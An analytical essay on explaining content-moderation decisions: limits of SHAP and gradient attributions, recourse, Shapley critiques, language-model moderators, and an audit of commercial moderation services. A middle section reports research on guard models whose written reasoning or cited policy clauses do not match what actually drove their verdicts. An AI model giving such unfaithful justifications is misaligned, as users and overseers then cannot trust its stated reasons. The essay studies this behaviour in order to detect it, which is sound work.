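A theorem about worst-case models doesn't show how attributions perform on networks that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with networks trained on tabular and image datasets. They tested whether the attributions revealed how each network behaved near the example being explained. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on most tasks. These results show that the problem isn't confined to specially constructed functions, but its size for moderation classifiers is uncertain because none of the datasets consisted of text.

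Their remedy is the repeated querying mentioned earlier. To find out whether a higher posting rate would raise the score, an analyst can submit many slightly higher values and record the scores. Submitting 2,000 values for each of ten signals, for example, would require 20,000 queries. These would take about five and a half hours at one query a second, or 20 seconds for an engineer who can score 1,000 inputs a second.

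Conclusions from repeated queries also depend on an assumption about how the score behaves between tested values, where it could jump. If the engineer knows that the score never changes by more than 0.5 per unit of posting rate, testing values 0.1 apart rules out any hidden peak more than 0.025 above both neighbouring scores. Without such a bound, the queries show only the scores at the tested values.

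### How far the theorem reaches moderation

The theorem covers continuous inputs, which can change by any small amount, so it applies most directly to account signals, pixel values and the embeddings that Integrated Gradients uses. A word, by contrast, is either present or masked. The closest variants of a post are therefore those with one word masked, and an analyst can score all of them.

Attributions can still leave out what those versions would show. The table compares the classifier used for the invented comment with a second one that gives the full comment the same score and its three words the same Shapley values.

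| Words present | Original classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| migrants | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| vermin | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| wrong | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| migrants, vermin | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| migrants, wrong | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| vermin, wrong | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| all three | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shapley values | 0.30, 0.50, −0.05 | 0.30, 0.50, −0.05 |

Masking "migrants" lowers the score to 0.35 in the original classifier, so the comment stays up. In the second classifier, the score falls only to 0.75, and the platform still removes the comment. If a platform reported only the three Shapley values, the user could not tell which situation applied, but a single query with "migrants" masked would show it.

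However, the direct check covers only the change that someone tries, and a user who rewrites the whole comment produces text very different from the tested versions.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) examines a related limit on how well attributions can predict the drop in score after deleting any group of features. It considers functions that return 1 only when every feature is present. With two words, deleting either one or both lowers the score by 1. Attributions of 1 each predict a drop of 2 for deleting both, while attributions of 0.5 each predict a drop of only 0.5 for deleting one.

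The paper conjectures that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of features. The number of possible deletions also grows exponentially, so the average error per deletion need not be larger in longer posts. With the best attributions, that average is 0.33 for two words and 0.25 for ten. Still, nobody should expect one number per word to predict the effect of every deletion.

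Giving up completeness is one way to avoid the theorem's assumptions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. It defines attributions for functions that equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, then adds these up to get attributions for other models. The plain gradient is not complete either, and it gives the correct sign in the posting-rate example. But it describes only tiny changes, so the account's owner could not use it to predict what would happen if they halved their posting rate.

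### When an explanation narrows down the possibilities

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, measure how much an explanation reveals about a model. They imagine someone who knows the model's type and the score it gave. Many models fit those facts, and an explanation can rule some of them out. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models are, as a group, less able to fit random labels, a standard measure of complexity. An explanation that only repeats the score is perfectly faithful but rules out no models.

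For a linear model, a gradient is highly informative, because the gradient and the score at one input determine the whole function. If the model may also have tiny, steep wiggles around a straight line, the gradient describes the wiggle at that input, and almost any overall line remains possible. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, and that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees unless the trees are shallow.

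They conclude that current explanations of single predictions are meaningless for audits unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. This seems too strong for a dispute about one post. Their measure concerns what someone learns about the model as a whole, but a person whose post was removed may need only one fact. A counterfactual (an altered input with a different outcome) is uninformative by that measure for differentiable functions in general, but it is still useful to that person if it provides a wording that stays up.

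One practical improvement, already proposed, is for developers to state that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. For the invented comment, the platform could write 50 slightly reworded versions and report how often masking "vermin" still reverses the removal.

### Recourse and robustness

Recourse means a change within the user's power that would produce a better outcome. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if its attribution points towards a change that works whenever one is within the user's reach. Many people also want explanations to be robust, so that similar inputs receive similar explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some continuous functions no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust.

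Their main illustration is a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. Let x be how much lighter the background is than the person, and suppose the site accepts a picture if x² is at least 0.49, so the background must be at least 0.7 lighter or darker than the person. Suppose the user can change x by up to 1.

- If x is between 0.3 and 0.7, only lightening the background works, so the attribution must be positive.
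- If x is between −0.7 and −0.3, only darkening it works, so the attribution must be negative.
- If x is between −0.3 and 0.3, both work, so the attribution may have either sign but must not be zero.

An attribution that changes gradually from negative to positive must pass through zero somewhere in the middle range. At that point it gives the user no direction in which to change the picture, although two are available. A method can avoid this only by jumping from one sign to the other, and then users get opposite advice for two almost identical pictures. In a test on one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and gradient methods all produced flat maps, although darkening the background would have been enough to get it accepted.

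The conflict between recourse and robustness disappears for some simple classifiers. If every mixture of two accepted inputs is also accepted, pointing to the nearest accepted input provides both. The contrast check does not meet this condition, because averaging a picture with a light background and one with a dark background can produce a picture with no contrast.

Where the conflict remains, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first. They also suggest reporting a set of options instead of a single direction, which for the invented comment means naming both "migrants" and "vermin". The theorem is a good reason not to dismiss an explanation just because a similar post received different advice, although it doesn't apply directly to wording, which changes in discrete steps.

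### The logical critique of Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva question whether Shapley values measure importance at all, a critique they first set out in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They define relevance using sets of features that, when held fixed, guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which nothing can be dropped without losing the guarantee, and irrelevant otherwise. Even exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and non-zero for an irrelevant one.

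*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features. The output to be explained is in the first row.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Whenever x₁ is 1, the output is 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. The Shapley calculation averages over absent features, treating 0 and 1 as equally likely. With both features absent, the average output is 0.75, and fixing x₁ at 1 raises it to 1. With x₂ fixed at 1, the average is 1.25, and fixing x₁ at 1 lowers it to 1. These effects, +0.25 and −0.25, cancel, so x₁ gets a Shapley value of 0, while the irrelevant x₂ gets 0.25.

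This cancellation requires outputs both above and below the one being explained, so it cannot occur when an analyst attributes a removal coded as 1, the highest possible output. If one word guarantees removal by itself, adding it can never reduce the average decision, so its Shapley value is positive unless the platform removes every version of the post. Milder versions of the problem can still occur. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

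In the invented comment, the Shapley value of "wrong" depends on whether the output being explained is the score or the decision. Every masked version that contains both "migrants" and "vermin" is removed, so "wrong" is irrelevant to the decision. By the critics' standard, its Shapley value of −0.05 for the score is therefore misleading. But the word did lower the score, and its Shapley value for the decision is 0, as the critics would want.

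*On Correcting SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) traces the fault to the quantity that the Shapley formula divides, not to the formula itself. The paper's replacement gives a set of features the value 1 if the set guarantees the output and 0 if it does not, then applies the usual formula. For the invented comment's removal, this gives 0.5 for "migrants", 0.5 for "vermin" and 0 for "wrong", the same scores as attributing the decision gives.

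The 2026 paper compares SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected values, on eleven datasets. It measures how well their rankings agree on the top five features, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.84 on one dataset with a decision tree, about 0.4 on a spam dataset and 0 on images of handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues describe these results as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the decision trees. Low agreement doesn't show which ranking is better, since the two tools are based on different definitions of importance.

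Defenders of SHAP have made two main replies. The first, quoted in the 2026 paper, is that researchers have used SHAP extensively and productively, with more than 34,000 citations of the original paper by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reasonably answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. The second reply is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) had assumed that the two should be closely connected if Shapley values capture importance correctly. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds that a score of zero for a crucial feature would mislead people however the score was interpreted.

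The second reply is stronger than the critics acknowledge. In the two-feature example, a score of zero means that the feature's effects in different combinations cancel out. An analyst who wants to know which words guarantee removal can search for those words instead. But the critics are right that many readers will take zero to mean "this did not matter", so a platform that publishes Shapley values should explain that zero does not mean this.

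### Related signals and evidence of a violation

Account signals often rise and fall together, which limits what a feature ranking can establish. Suppose account age and follower count are so closely related that a classifier can rely on either. Retraining might produce one version that relies more on age and another, equally accurate, that relies more on followers. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked by the software Lean, that no ranking can then meet three requirements at once: reflecting what each model does, staying the same across such models and ranking every pair of features.

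Its solution is to average attributions over many trained models and accept a tie between related signals. That makes sense for describing what a training process tends to produce. But the ranking for a past ban should reflect the model version that made the decision, even if another version would have used the signals differently.

A feature can also affect a score without being evidence of a violation. Suppose widely viewed posts attract more user reports whether or not they break a rule. A classifier can correct for this by reducing the report count by an amount that grows with views. Views then get a negative attribution, even if harmful and harmless posts are viewed equally often. Such features are called suppressors, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that assign importance to them.

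That paper treats the credit given to the number of views as a defect. The credit seems correct as an explanation of a removal, because the number of views did change the score. But it would be a mistake to conclude that having few views is a sign of breaking the rules.

### Inferences about a single removal

If the analyst has replayed the decision on the version that made it, these inferences are justified:

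- If masking a word reverses the decision, that word was necessary for the removal, compared with that mask.
- If the platform removes every tested version that contains certain words, those words were sufficient among the versions tested.
- If replacing one group's name with another lowers the score, the choice of name affected the score of this post.
- A word's exact Shapley value is its average effect on the chosen output, given the features and comparison input used.

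These are not:

- A large attribution does not prove that masking the word would have kept the post up.
- A positive or negative sign does not establish which way to change an account signal.
- A value of zero does not prove that a feature had no effect.
- An attribution for one post does not establish how the classifier treats other posts, or how a retrained version would treat this one.
- No attribution proves that a word broke a rule, or that the platform intended to penalise the subject it refers to.

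## Attribution when the classifier is a language model

A language model moderator receives the platform's written policy and the post in one prompt and returns a verdict, such as "remove" or the number of the rule the post breaks. TikTok's ranker, which answers Yes or No, is a simple case, and Meta's change of systems is making such moderators more common. Masking words in the post still works as before, but the post is now a small part of the input, and anything else in the prompt can also affect the verdict.

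### The policy and the prompt as features

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bluesky's moderation policy has about 3,000 words and Meta's about 26,000. The five words of "Calling migrants vermin is wrong" would make up less than 0.2% of a prompt that contains Bluesky's policy.

Majumdar and colleagues tested how much that policy text matters. They labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and divided the policy into definitions of the labels, the principles behind them, and detailed rules on scope and exceptions. They then prompted several models with more or fewer of these parts. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation.

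Yet 95% to 96% of a model's predictions stayed the same across the different prompts. Both results can hold because harmful posts are rare. Suppose a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts with a short policy and only 40 of those 80 with the full one. Then 96% of its verdicts are unchanged, but it flags half as many posts. Reports of how often a policy change alters verdicts should therefore include a separate figure for flagged posts.

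Examples in the prompt also affect the verdict. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the longer policy text with ten past decisions per label, the open model Gemma 4 caught 92% of the harmful random posts instead of 67%. Its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31, which means it flagged about twice as many harmless posts. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), retrieving past decisions for each post raised one model's rate of choosing exactly the right rule by 5 to 22 percentage points. If a platform retrieves examples this way, two similar posts may get different verdicts because the search found different examples for each.

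Rewording a rule can change the outcome even if the meaning stays the same. *SemTree* (2026) uses a clause that bans sellers from claiming a product makes people taller, unless the claim concerns children's development. A model given the whole clause as one question flagged 42 listings, 24 of them wrongly. Asking about the claim first and the exemption second cut the wrong flags to 5 but caused the model to miss 3 real violations.

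Background notes can have even larger effects. *SoftHateBench* (2026) tests models on hate speech that never states its hostile conclusion. Adding the unstated premise to the prompt raised one small model's detection rate from 23.0% to 92.4% on the hardest examples. Some of that gain may come from hostility in the premise itself rather than from better reasoning. If a platform's software puts a summary or context note before each post, the attribution should give that added text its own share.

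The choice of features again depends on who is asking. For an author, who can't edit the policy, it makes sense to hold the policy fixed and mask words in the post. An engineer who suspects a badly drafted rule should hold the post fixed and delete or rewrite clauses. The version of Bluesky's policy that Majumdar and colleagues used has 177 rules, and therefore 15,576 pairs of rules, so the interaction methods for long inputs described earlier may be worth the extra computation here.

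Clauses also depend on one another more explicitly than words do. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) distinguishes rules that override others, rules that must be met before another applies, and rules that change another's threshold. Deleting a definition can disable a ban several pages away. Deleting an exemption can make the content more likely to be removed, so the exemption gets a negative attribution, as "wrong" did in the invented comment.

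### When repeated runs differ

A language model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At a temperature of 0 the model takes the most probable token, although tiny rounding differences on a busy server can still change which token that is when the top probabilities are nearly equal.

If the model writes some reasoning r before its verdict, its chance of removing the post is an average over everything it might have written:

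P(remove) = Σ over r of P(r | policy, post) × P(remove | r, policy, post)

The platform acted on one verdict sampled from the model's output distribution. Running the model again may produce a different verdict even if nothing in the system has changed, so the log has to include the reasoning from the original run. An analyst can attribute the probability of removal, P(remove), to words or clauses, but estimating it takes repeated runs.

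Suppose a model removes a post in 80% of runs, and in 60% when a certain word is masked. With 20 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the 20-point effect could easily be chance. With 100 runs of each, it is about 6 points, which is small enough to distinguish the effect from chance. But leave-one-out on a 40-word post then takes 4,100 queries, compared with 41 at one run per version. If the model answers without reasoning first and the service returns the probabilities of the verdict tokens, far fewer queries are needed. If the model reasons first, those probabilities apply only to the reasoning in that run, so repeated runs are still needed.

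Setting the temperature to 0, as Majumdar and colleagues did, removes most of this variation but does not make the verdict robust. The verdict may still change if someone reorders the rules.

### Reasoning, justifications and measurements

People use the word "reason" for three outputs that give quite different evidence.

Reasoning written before the verdict can affect it, because the model generates the verdict with that text in its context. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard, designed to apply a policy supplied in the prompt, writes its reasoning first and, according to *CourtGuard* (2026), returns the reasoning and verdict in separate channels. But the verdict does not have to follow from the reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guard models that identify a harm in their reasoning and then answer "safe", and others that argue a text is harmless and then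 answer "unsafe". Training on examples with consistent reasoning reduced both errors. Consistent reasoning can still be unfaithful, since a model can write an argument that supports a verdict it would have reached anyway. Someone who runs the model can test this by editing the reasoning, letting the model continue from there and recording whether the verdict changes.

A justification requested after the verdict cannot have affected it. The justification may still be accurate, but the model writes it with the verdict in view and can tailor it to fit. Some justifications are even further removed from the decision. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models explain why tweets censored in five countries should be moderated, and people then rated the explanations. The models had not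 made the censorship decisions, so the ratings measure how plausible the explanations are.

A measured attribution comes from changing the input and recording how the model's decision changes, and it needn't be a list of word scores. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) explain a model's individual verdicts with concepts, check those explanations, and condense them into a short set of general rules. On seven datasets of harmful content, the rules closely matched the model's decisions. This shows that the rules predict the verdicts, but deletion tests are still necessary to find out what drove a particular verdict.

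### What models quoted when asked to justify a verdict

In the Bluesky study, Majumdar and colleagues asked models to justify their labels after returning them. They requested two or three sentences of explanation and exact policy quotes supporting the decision, and told the models not to describe their reasoning process or any alternatives they had considered. They analysed these answers for the 1,000 posts that Bluesky itself had already labelled as harmful.

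Gemma 4 never quoted 50.3% of the 177 rules, and Qwen3.5, another open model, never quoted 47.5%. The posts came from nine categories of harm, so rules about copyright or spam had little chance to apply. Other unquoted rules may still have affected the verdicts, since a definition can shape a verdict without being the obvious passage to quote.

The two models quoted much the same rules when they chose the same label, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their citation counts, but the correlation fell to 0.58 when their labels differed. In one disagreement, over a crude post that insulted both Christians and the reader, Gemma 4 focused on the religious insult and labelled the post intolerant, while Qwen3.5 focused on the language and labelled it rude. When the models disagreed over whether a post was rude or harmless, Gemma 4 more often quoted the definition of "rude" and Qwen3.5 more often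 quoted the exceptions.

These patterns fit two explanations. The quoted rules may have driven the verdicts, or each model may have picked a label first and then looked for a passage that matched it, since the request for quotes came after the label. Deleting the exceptions and rerunning Qwen3.5 would help separate these explanations, but reading the quotes would not. Two of the researchers also judged which model had better policy support for its own decision, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.25.

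The quotes are still useful to whoever writes the policy. When one model cites a rule and the other cites its exception, their disagreement shows where the wording needs work, even if neither citation is faithful.

### Changing the stated reason

The most direct test of whether a verdict depends on the rule is to change the rule and keep the case fixed. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) did this with five open models on cases from 20 areas, including platform policy. Deleting the rule changed 5.3% of verdicts, reversing its obligations changed 7.0%, and swapping it for a rule from another area changed 8.2%. Yet the four general-purpose models got 90% to 92% of the original cases right.

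Removing the rule lowered the general-purpose models' accuracy by at most four points, but this doesn't show that they ignored the rules, because most of these cases can be judged without one. On the few cases where deletion turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, swapping the rule changed 73% to 100% of verdicts. Those percentages are high partly because the researchers selected these cases for their sensitivity to deletion. The prompt also cut off every rule after 300 characters, so the decisive words may sometimes have been missing even before the rule was removed.

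The researchers told the models to quote the most relevant policy clause before giving a verdict. No model became significantly more accurate, and one lost 2.8 points on the cases where verdicts had not responded to the rule.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) used a tighter test in *LPG*. They took conversations that broke a known rule and deleted only that rule, which made "safe" the correct answer. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply written policies, did so in only 36%.

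Li and colleagues then built their own guard model, also called LPG, which identifies the clauses a text violates. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) found that the model identified the right clause 91% to 95% of the time, but replacing that clause with a permissive version barely changed its verdict. This is probably the clearest evidence that a model can cite the correct rule even when its verdict doesn't depend on that rule.

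The same paper explains why ordinary benchmarks miss the problem. On four of seven public benchmarks, a simple word-counting model that never received the policy did so well that the benchmark could not show whether a detector used the policy. The remedy is to cross policies with cases, so that the same case is judged under different policies. For moderation, one forum would allow quoted insults and ban adverts, while another would do the reverse. A post quoting an insult and a post advertising shoes would each be a violation in exactly one forum, so neither the post nor the policy alone would predict the verdict. On the paper's own crossed benchmark, the fast detectors failed and step-by-step reasoning succeeded.

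Most of the models in these deletion tests are small or no longer current, and the gains from reasoning suggest that stronger ones would do better. But larger models have also had trouble when the rules change. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on comments under four sets of rules, for settings such as a gaming chat and a shopping site. The models struggled to update their verdicts, especially when a rule permitted something they would normally treat as harmful.

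*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gpt-oss-safeguard names the right rules. The tests used conversations with chatbots, each breaking about six of the 16 to 33 rules in a policy. The larger version of the model, with 120 billion parameters, named the exact set of broken rules in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent of one another, but in only 2.0% when the policies included exceptions and conditions, as real ones do. GPT-5.5 scored 54.0% and 35.3%. Exact match is a strict standard, because missing one rule out of six counts as failure. But even by a more lenient measure, 52% of the rules that appeared in either gpt-oss-safeguard's list or the correct list appeared in only one of them. A wrong list of rules can't soundly justify a removal, although it might still faithfully reflect the model's mistake.

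### Adding a cue

Changing a stated reason cannot reveal influences that the model's explanation omits. To find those, an analyst can add a cue that should not affect the verdict and check whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose that adding the line "Three users reported this post" to a harmless comment raises removals from 8 in 20 runs to 18 in 20. About ten of those 18 removals are then due to the line. If only three of the 18 explanations mention the reports, at least seven of the removals caused by the line came with an explanation that omitted it. These omissions count as evidence only because the line changed the verdicts, since an explanation need not mention a line that had no effect.

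The order in which a policy prompt lists its rules can affect the verdict. When Li and colleagues shuffled the rules without changing their wording, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B gave consistent verdicts 80% of the time, and 89% when it reasoned first. A justification made up of policy quotes cannot show this effect.

### A cited clause that can be deleted

Suppose a platform gives a language model its policy and the comment "Calling migrants vermin is wrong." In 20 runs, the model removes the comment every time and cites clause 4, which bans harassment. An engineer then deletes clause 4 and runs the model 20 more times, and it still removes the comment in 19 of them.

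The test shows that removal did not require clause 4, at least when the rest of the policy stayed in place. The difference between 20 and 19 removals is not evidence that the clause had a small effect, because both counts can easily come from the same underlying probability. With only 20 runs, the true removal rate without the clause could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

Nor does it show that the citation was empty. Clause 7, which bans hateful conduct, may cover the same ground. Deleting each clause alone and then both together would distinguish two very different situations:

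| Clauses left in the policy | Removals in 20 runs if clause 7 is a substitute | Removals in 20 runs if neither clause matters much |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 only | 19 | 19 |
| 4 only | 20 | 20 |
| neither | 3 | 18 |
| Shapley values of 4 and 7 | 0.45 and 0.40 | 0.08 and 0.03 |

In the first situation, either clause is enough for removal, and the model cited one of two real reasons. In the second, the model removes the comment under almost any policy. Its decision then comes from its training or from some other part of the prompt, and the cited clause explains little about it.

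Overlapping rules are common in other fields. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 models explain refusals under rules for public benefits and computer access. Software could work out every true reason for these refusals. One family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home. The model mentioned only the assets, so the family could have spent them and been refused again because of the home. When a refusal had several reasons and the explanation fully covered at least one, the applicant could not succeed by changing only what the explanation cited in 37% of cases.

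In the invented case, the engineer could also delete an unrelated clause, such as one on spam, to check whether shortening or renumbering the policy is enough to change the verdict. Another check is to read what the model cites after clause 4 is deleted. Citing clause 7 would be consistent with that clause acting as a substitute, while citing the deleted clause would mean that the model is not taking its quotes from the policy it was given.

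The engineer could also add a sentence saying that users may quote an insult in order to condemn it. If removals drop to 2 in 20, the model can apply the distinction and the fault lies in the policy. If they stay at 19, the model may be confusing quoting an insult with using one. Zhang and colleagues found that even GPT-5.5 sometimes takes a statement as the speaker's own view when the speaker has rejected it or attributed it to someone else.

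### What written reasons can do that word scores cannot

Unlike a value of 0.65 for "vermin", a written reason can name the rule the user supposedly broke. It can also reveal how the model interpreted the sentence. Anyone can spot and dispute the mistake in "The user compares migrants to vermin", which no set of word scores could express. Written reasons also help human moderators. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models that point reviewers to the relevant clauses of a long policy.

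Written reasons also reduce the number of queries needed for measurement. Deleting each of Bluesky's 177 rules in turn, with 20 runs each, takes 3,540 queries. If the model names a clause, testing only that clause takes 20 queries, plus 20 more for the original policy. The justification can help even if it is unfaithful, because the deletion test will reveal a wrong guess. However, the guess can miss an important clause, so a failed test is a reason to test other clauses.

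A platform can also build the reasons into the decision by asking the model about each clause separately and combining the answers with ordinary software. The platform then has a record of exactly which answers led to a removal, although the model may have misjudged the post in any of them. In *SemTree*, each of the three violations that the split clause missed had a recorded exemption decision, so a reviewer knew which question to correct. Judging one rule at a time also raised gpt-oss-safeguard's exact matches on policies with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%, partly because the researchers had already gathered the relevant context for each rule. With a policy like Bluesky's, this could take 177 calls for a single post, so a platform might reserve it for appeals.

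## What outside auditors have found and what stops them

A platform can run all of these tests on its own moderation system, but an outsider usually has only a set of test posts, an account with a moderation service and a limited number of queries. Hartmann and colleagues still learned a lot with these resources in their 2025 audit of five commercial services.

### Error rates

Between March and August 2024, the auditors sent about five million queries to services run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. Their test posts came from four public datasets: Civil Comments, HateXplain, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and the partly machine-written ToxiGen. The last two concentrate on implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or threats.

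Each service returns several scores, for categories such as threats and insults. The auditors chose the categories closest to each dataset's labels and used the highest score among them. That seems a reasonable way to compare services with different categories, but it flags more posts, both hateful and harmless, than any single category would. In the table, the first number is the percentage of harmless posts that a service flagged, and the second is the percentage of hateful posts that it missed.

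| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 | 13 / 25 | 7 / 52 |
| Google | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 | 50 / 22 | 39 / 36 |
| Microsoft | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 | 32 / 42 | 16 / 64 |
| OpenAI | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 | 9 / 53 | 6 / 33 |
| Perspective | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 | 22 / 55 | 1 / 75 |

All five services had trouble with implicit hate. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful posts in ToxiGen, and Microsoft missed nearly two thirds. Google missed fewer, but it also flagged many harmless posts. Of 400 ToxiGen posts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, it flagged 385, which must include at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

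Some of these errors come from the threshold rather than the classifier. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored a hateful post higher than a harmless one in 83% of pairs, yet it classified only 62% of the posts correctly. It flagged hardly any harmless posts, so a site could have lowered the threshold and caught far more hate before false alarms became a serious problem.

The error rates reported for OpenAI on ToxiGen are inconsistent with its reported accuracy. Half the posts are hateful, so error rates of 5.6% and 33.2% imply an accuracy of 80.6%, but the paper reports 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), a preliminary version of the audit, gives the two rates as 33.2% and 56.0%, which don't fit either. Rates of 3.32% and 56.0% would match the reported accuracy. A misplaced decimal point seems likely, and OpenAI may have missed over half of the implicit hate instead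 of a third.

### Swapping the names of groups

A high error rate for posts about one group may only mean that those posts are harder to classify. The auditors therefore replaced words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. They used 34 neutral word pairs to produce 25,738 sentence pairs from templates and 9,190 based on HateXplain. For each sentence pair, they subtracted the marginalised version's score from the dominant version's, so a negative number means the marginalised version scored higher.

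Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores in all five services. Compared with the dominant group's name, "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24, and the broader label raised them by 0.05. The difference for "gay" is large enough to decide many cases. With a threshold of 0.70, a site would remove a comment that scores 0.75 with "gay" but keep the same comment if it scores 0.51 with the dominant group's name. Amazon's service had the largest differences for Muslims and Jews, although these differences disappeared in hateful sentences. Words for Latino people usually scored lower than words for white people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

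Differences were generally smaller in hateful sentences, which the auditors attributed to scores already near the maximum. Comparing log-odds would have reduced this effect.

A swap is good evidence because only one thing changes, but it assumes that both versions should get the same score. That assumption is safe for a template such as "I am a gay man" but less safe for HateXplain, where a sentence built around a stereotype of one group may make little sense about another. Annotators had labelled as hate speech 85% of the HateXplain sentences that contain these words.

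### SHAP on the misclassified posts

Swaps test only the words that someone thought of testing. To look for others, the auditors ran SHAP on the HateXplain and ToxiGen posts that each service had misclassified, replacing absent words with a mask token. Even limited to those posts, this stage took over a million queries, which is why the requests to Perspective and Microsoft took two weeks. The auditors then grouped similar words, such as "woman" and "female", and averaged the SHAP values within each group.

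Names of groups ranked among the most influential words in harmless posts that the services had flagged. For OpenAI on ToxiGen, the top five were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians", and 26 of Google's top 50 words were names of identities. In hateful posts that the services had missed, pleasant words often lowered the score the most. "Lucky" was in the top five for three of the services on ToxiGen, and "health" for two. A classifier that gives pleasant words this much weight will tend to miss contempt that is phrased politely.

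The individual values are less reliable than the general pattern because the auditors used BERT's tokenizer and mask token with every service. Any service built on another kind of model would have received a stray word in brackets instead of a blank. Microsoft's lists also include fragments such as "ist", "ple" and "unce", which are hard to interpret.

The query budget was also small. The auditors later read a 5% sample of the errors, 2,014 posts, so there were about 40,000 errors. Using all five million queries for SHAP would have allowed about 125 per error. That may be enough to find the one word that dominates a short post, but not to rank words with similar SHAP values.

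The list also has a selection problem, because a harmless post gets onto it only if its score was high. Some of the post's words will therefore normally have positive SHAP values, and the names of groups are common in datasets about hate. To show that these names are especially associated with errors, the auditors would also have needed SHAP values for correctly classified posts.

### Where swaps and SHAP disagree

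The two methods give many of the same results. Both single out words for gay people, and both suggest that Microsoft and Perspective treat some groups favourably. Swapping in words for Latino and Asian people often lowered the score, and the words "asian" and "latin" lowered it in hateful HateXplain posts that these services missed.

Google's treatment of posts about Muslims is harder to explain. The error rates suggested a large bias, and "hindu", "mormon" and "christians" were among the words with the highest SHAP values in Google's false positives. Yet the swaps showed no large effect for Muslims. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the errors may come from related words such as "Islam", which the swaps left in place.

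Google's service may instead respond to religion in general. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" would then change the score little, because both words raise it, while masking "Muslim" would lower it considerably. The swap result and the SHAP value could both be correct, because the swap compares "Muslim" with another religious word and SHAP compares it with a mask. Replacing "Muslim" with "person" in the same sentences would help decide between these explanations.

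### Assigning causes to the errors

Two of the auditors then read the 2,014 sampled errors and assigned each one a cause. Depending on the service, 6% to 9% of the false positives were counter-speech, and 6% to 27% were neutral sentences that mentioned a group. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the false negatives. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a service flags counter-speech. Measuring that requires a separate collection of counter-speech, such as the expert replies that Gligorić and colleagues used.

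The auditors used SHAP values when assigning a cause to each error. If SHAP highlighted only the group's name in a neutral sentence, they recorded the error as bias against that group. The number of errors in this category therefore isn't independent evidence that the names caused them. The auditors could have tested this diagnosis by swapping the name in each sentence, with one extra query per sentence.

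The categories are also somewhat uncertain. Two people independently coded 30% of the posts, and their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.6, excluding posts that one of them was unsure about. One person then coded each of the remaining posts.

The audit gives strong evidence, mainly from the swaps, that these services overreact to the names of some groups. Its evidence about why a service flagged any particular post is much weaker. The audit covers only English text and the versions running in 2024. The auditors repeated the error-rate measurements and the swaps about three months later, with consistent results, but ran the SHAP stage only once.

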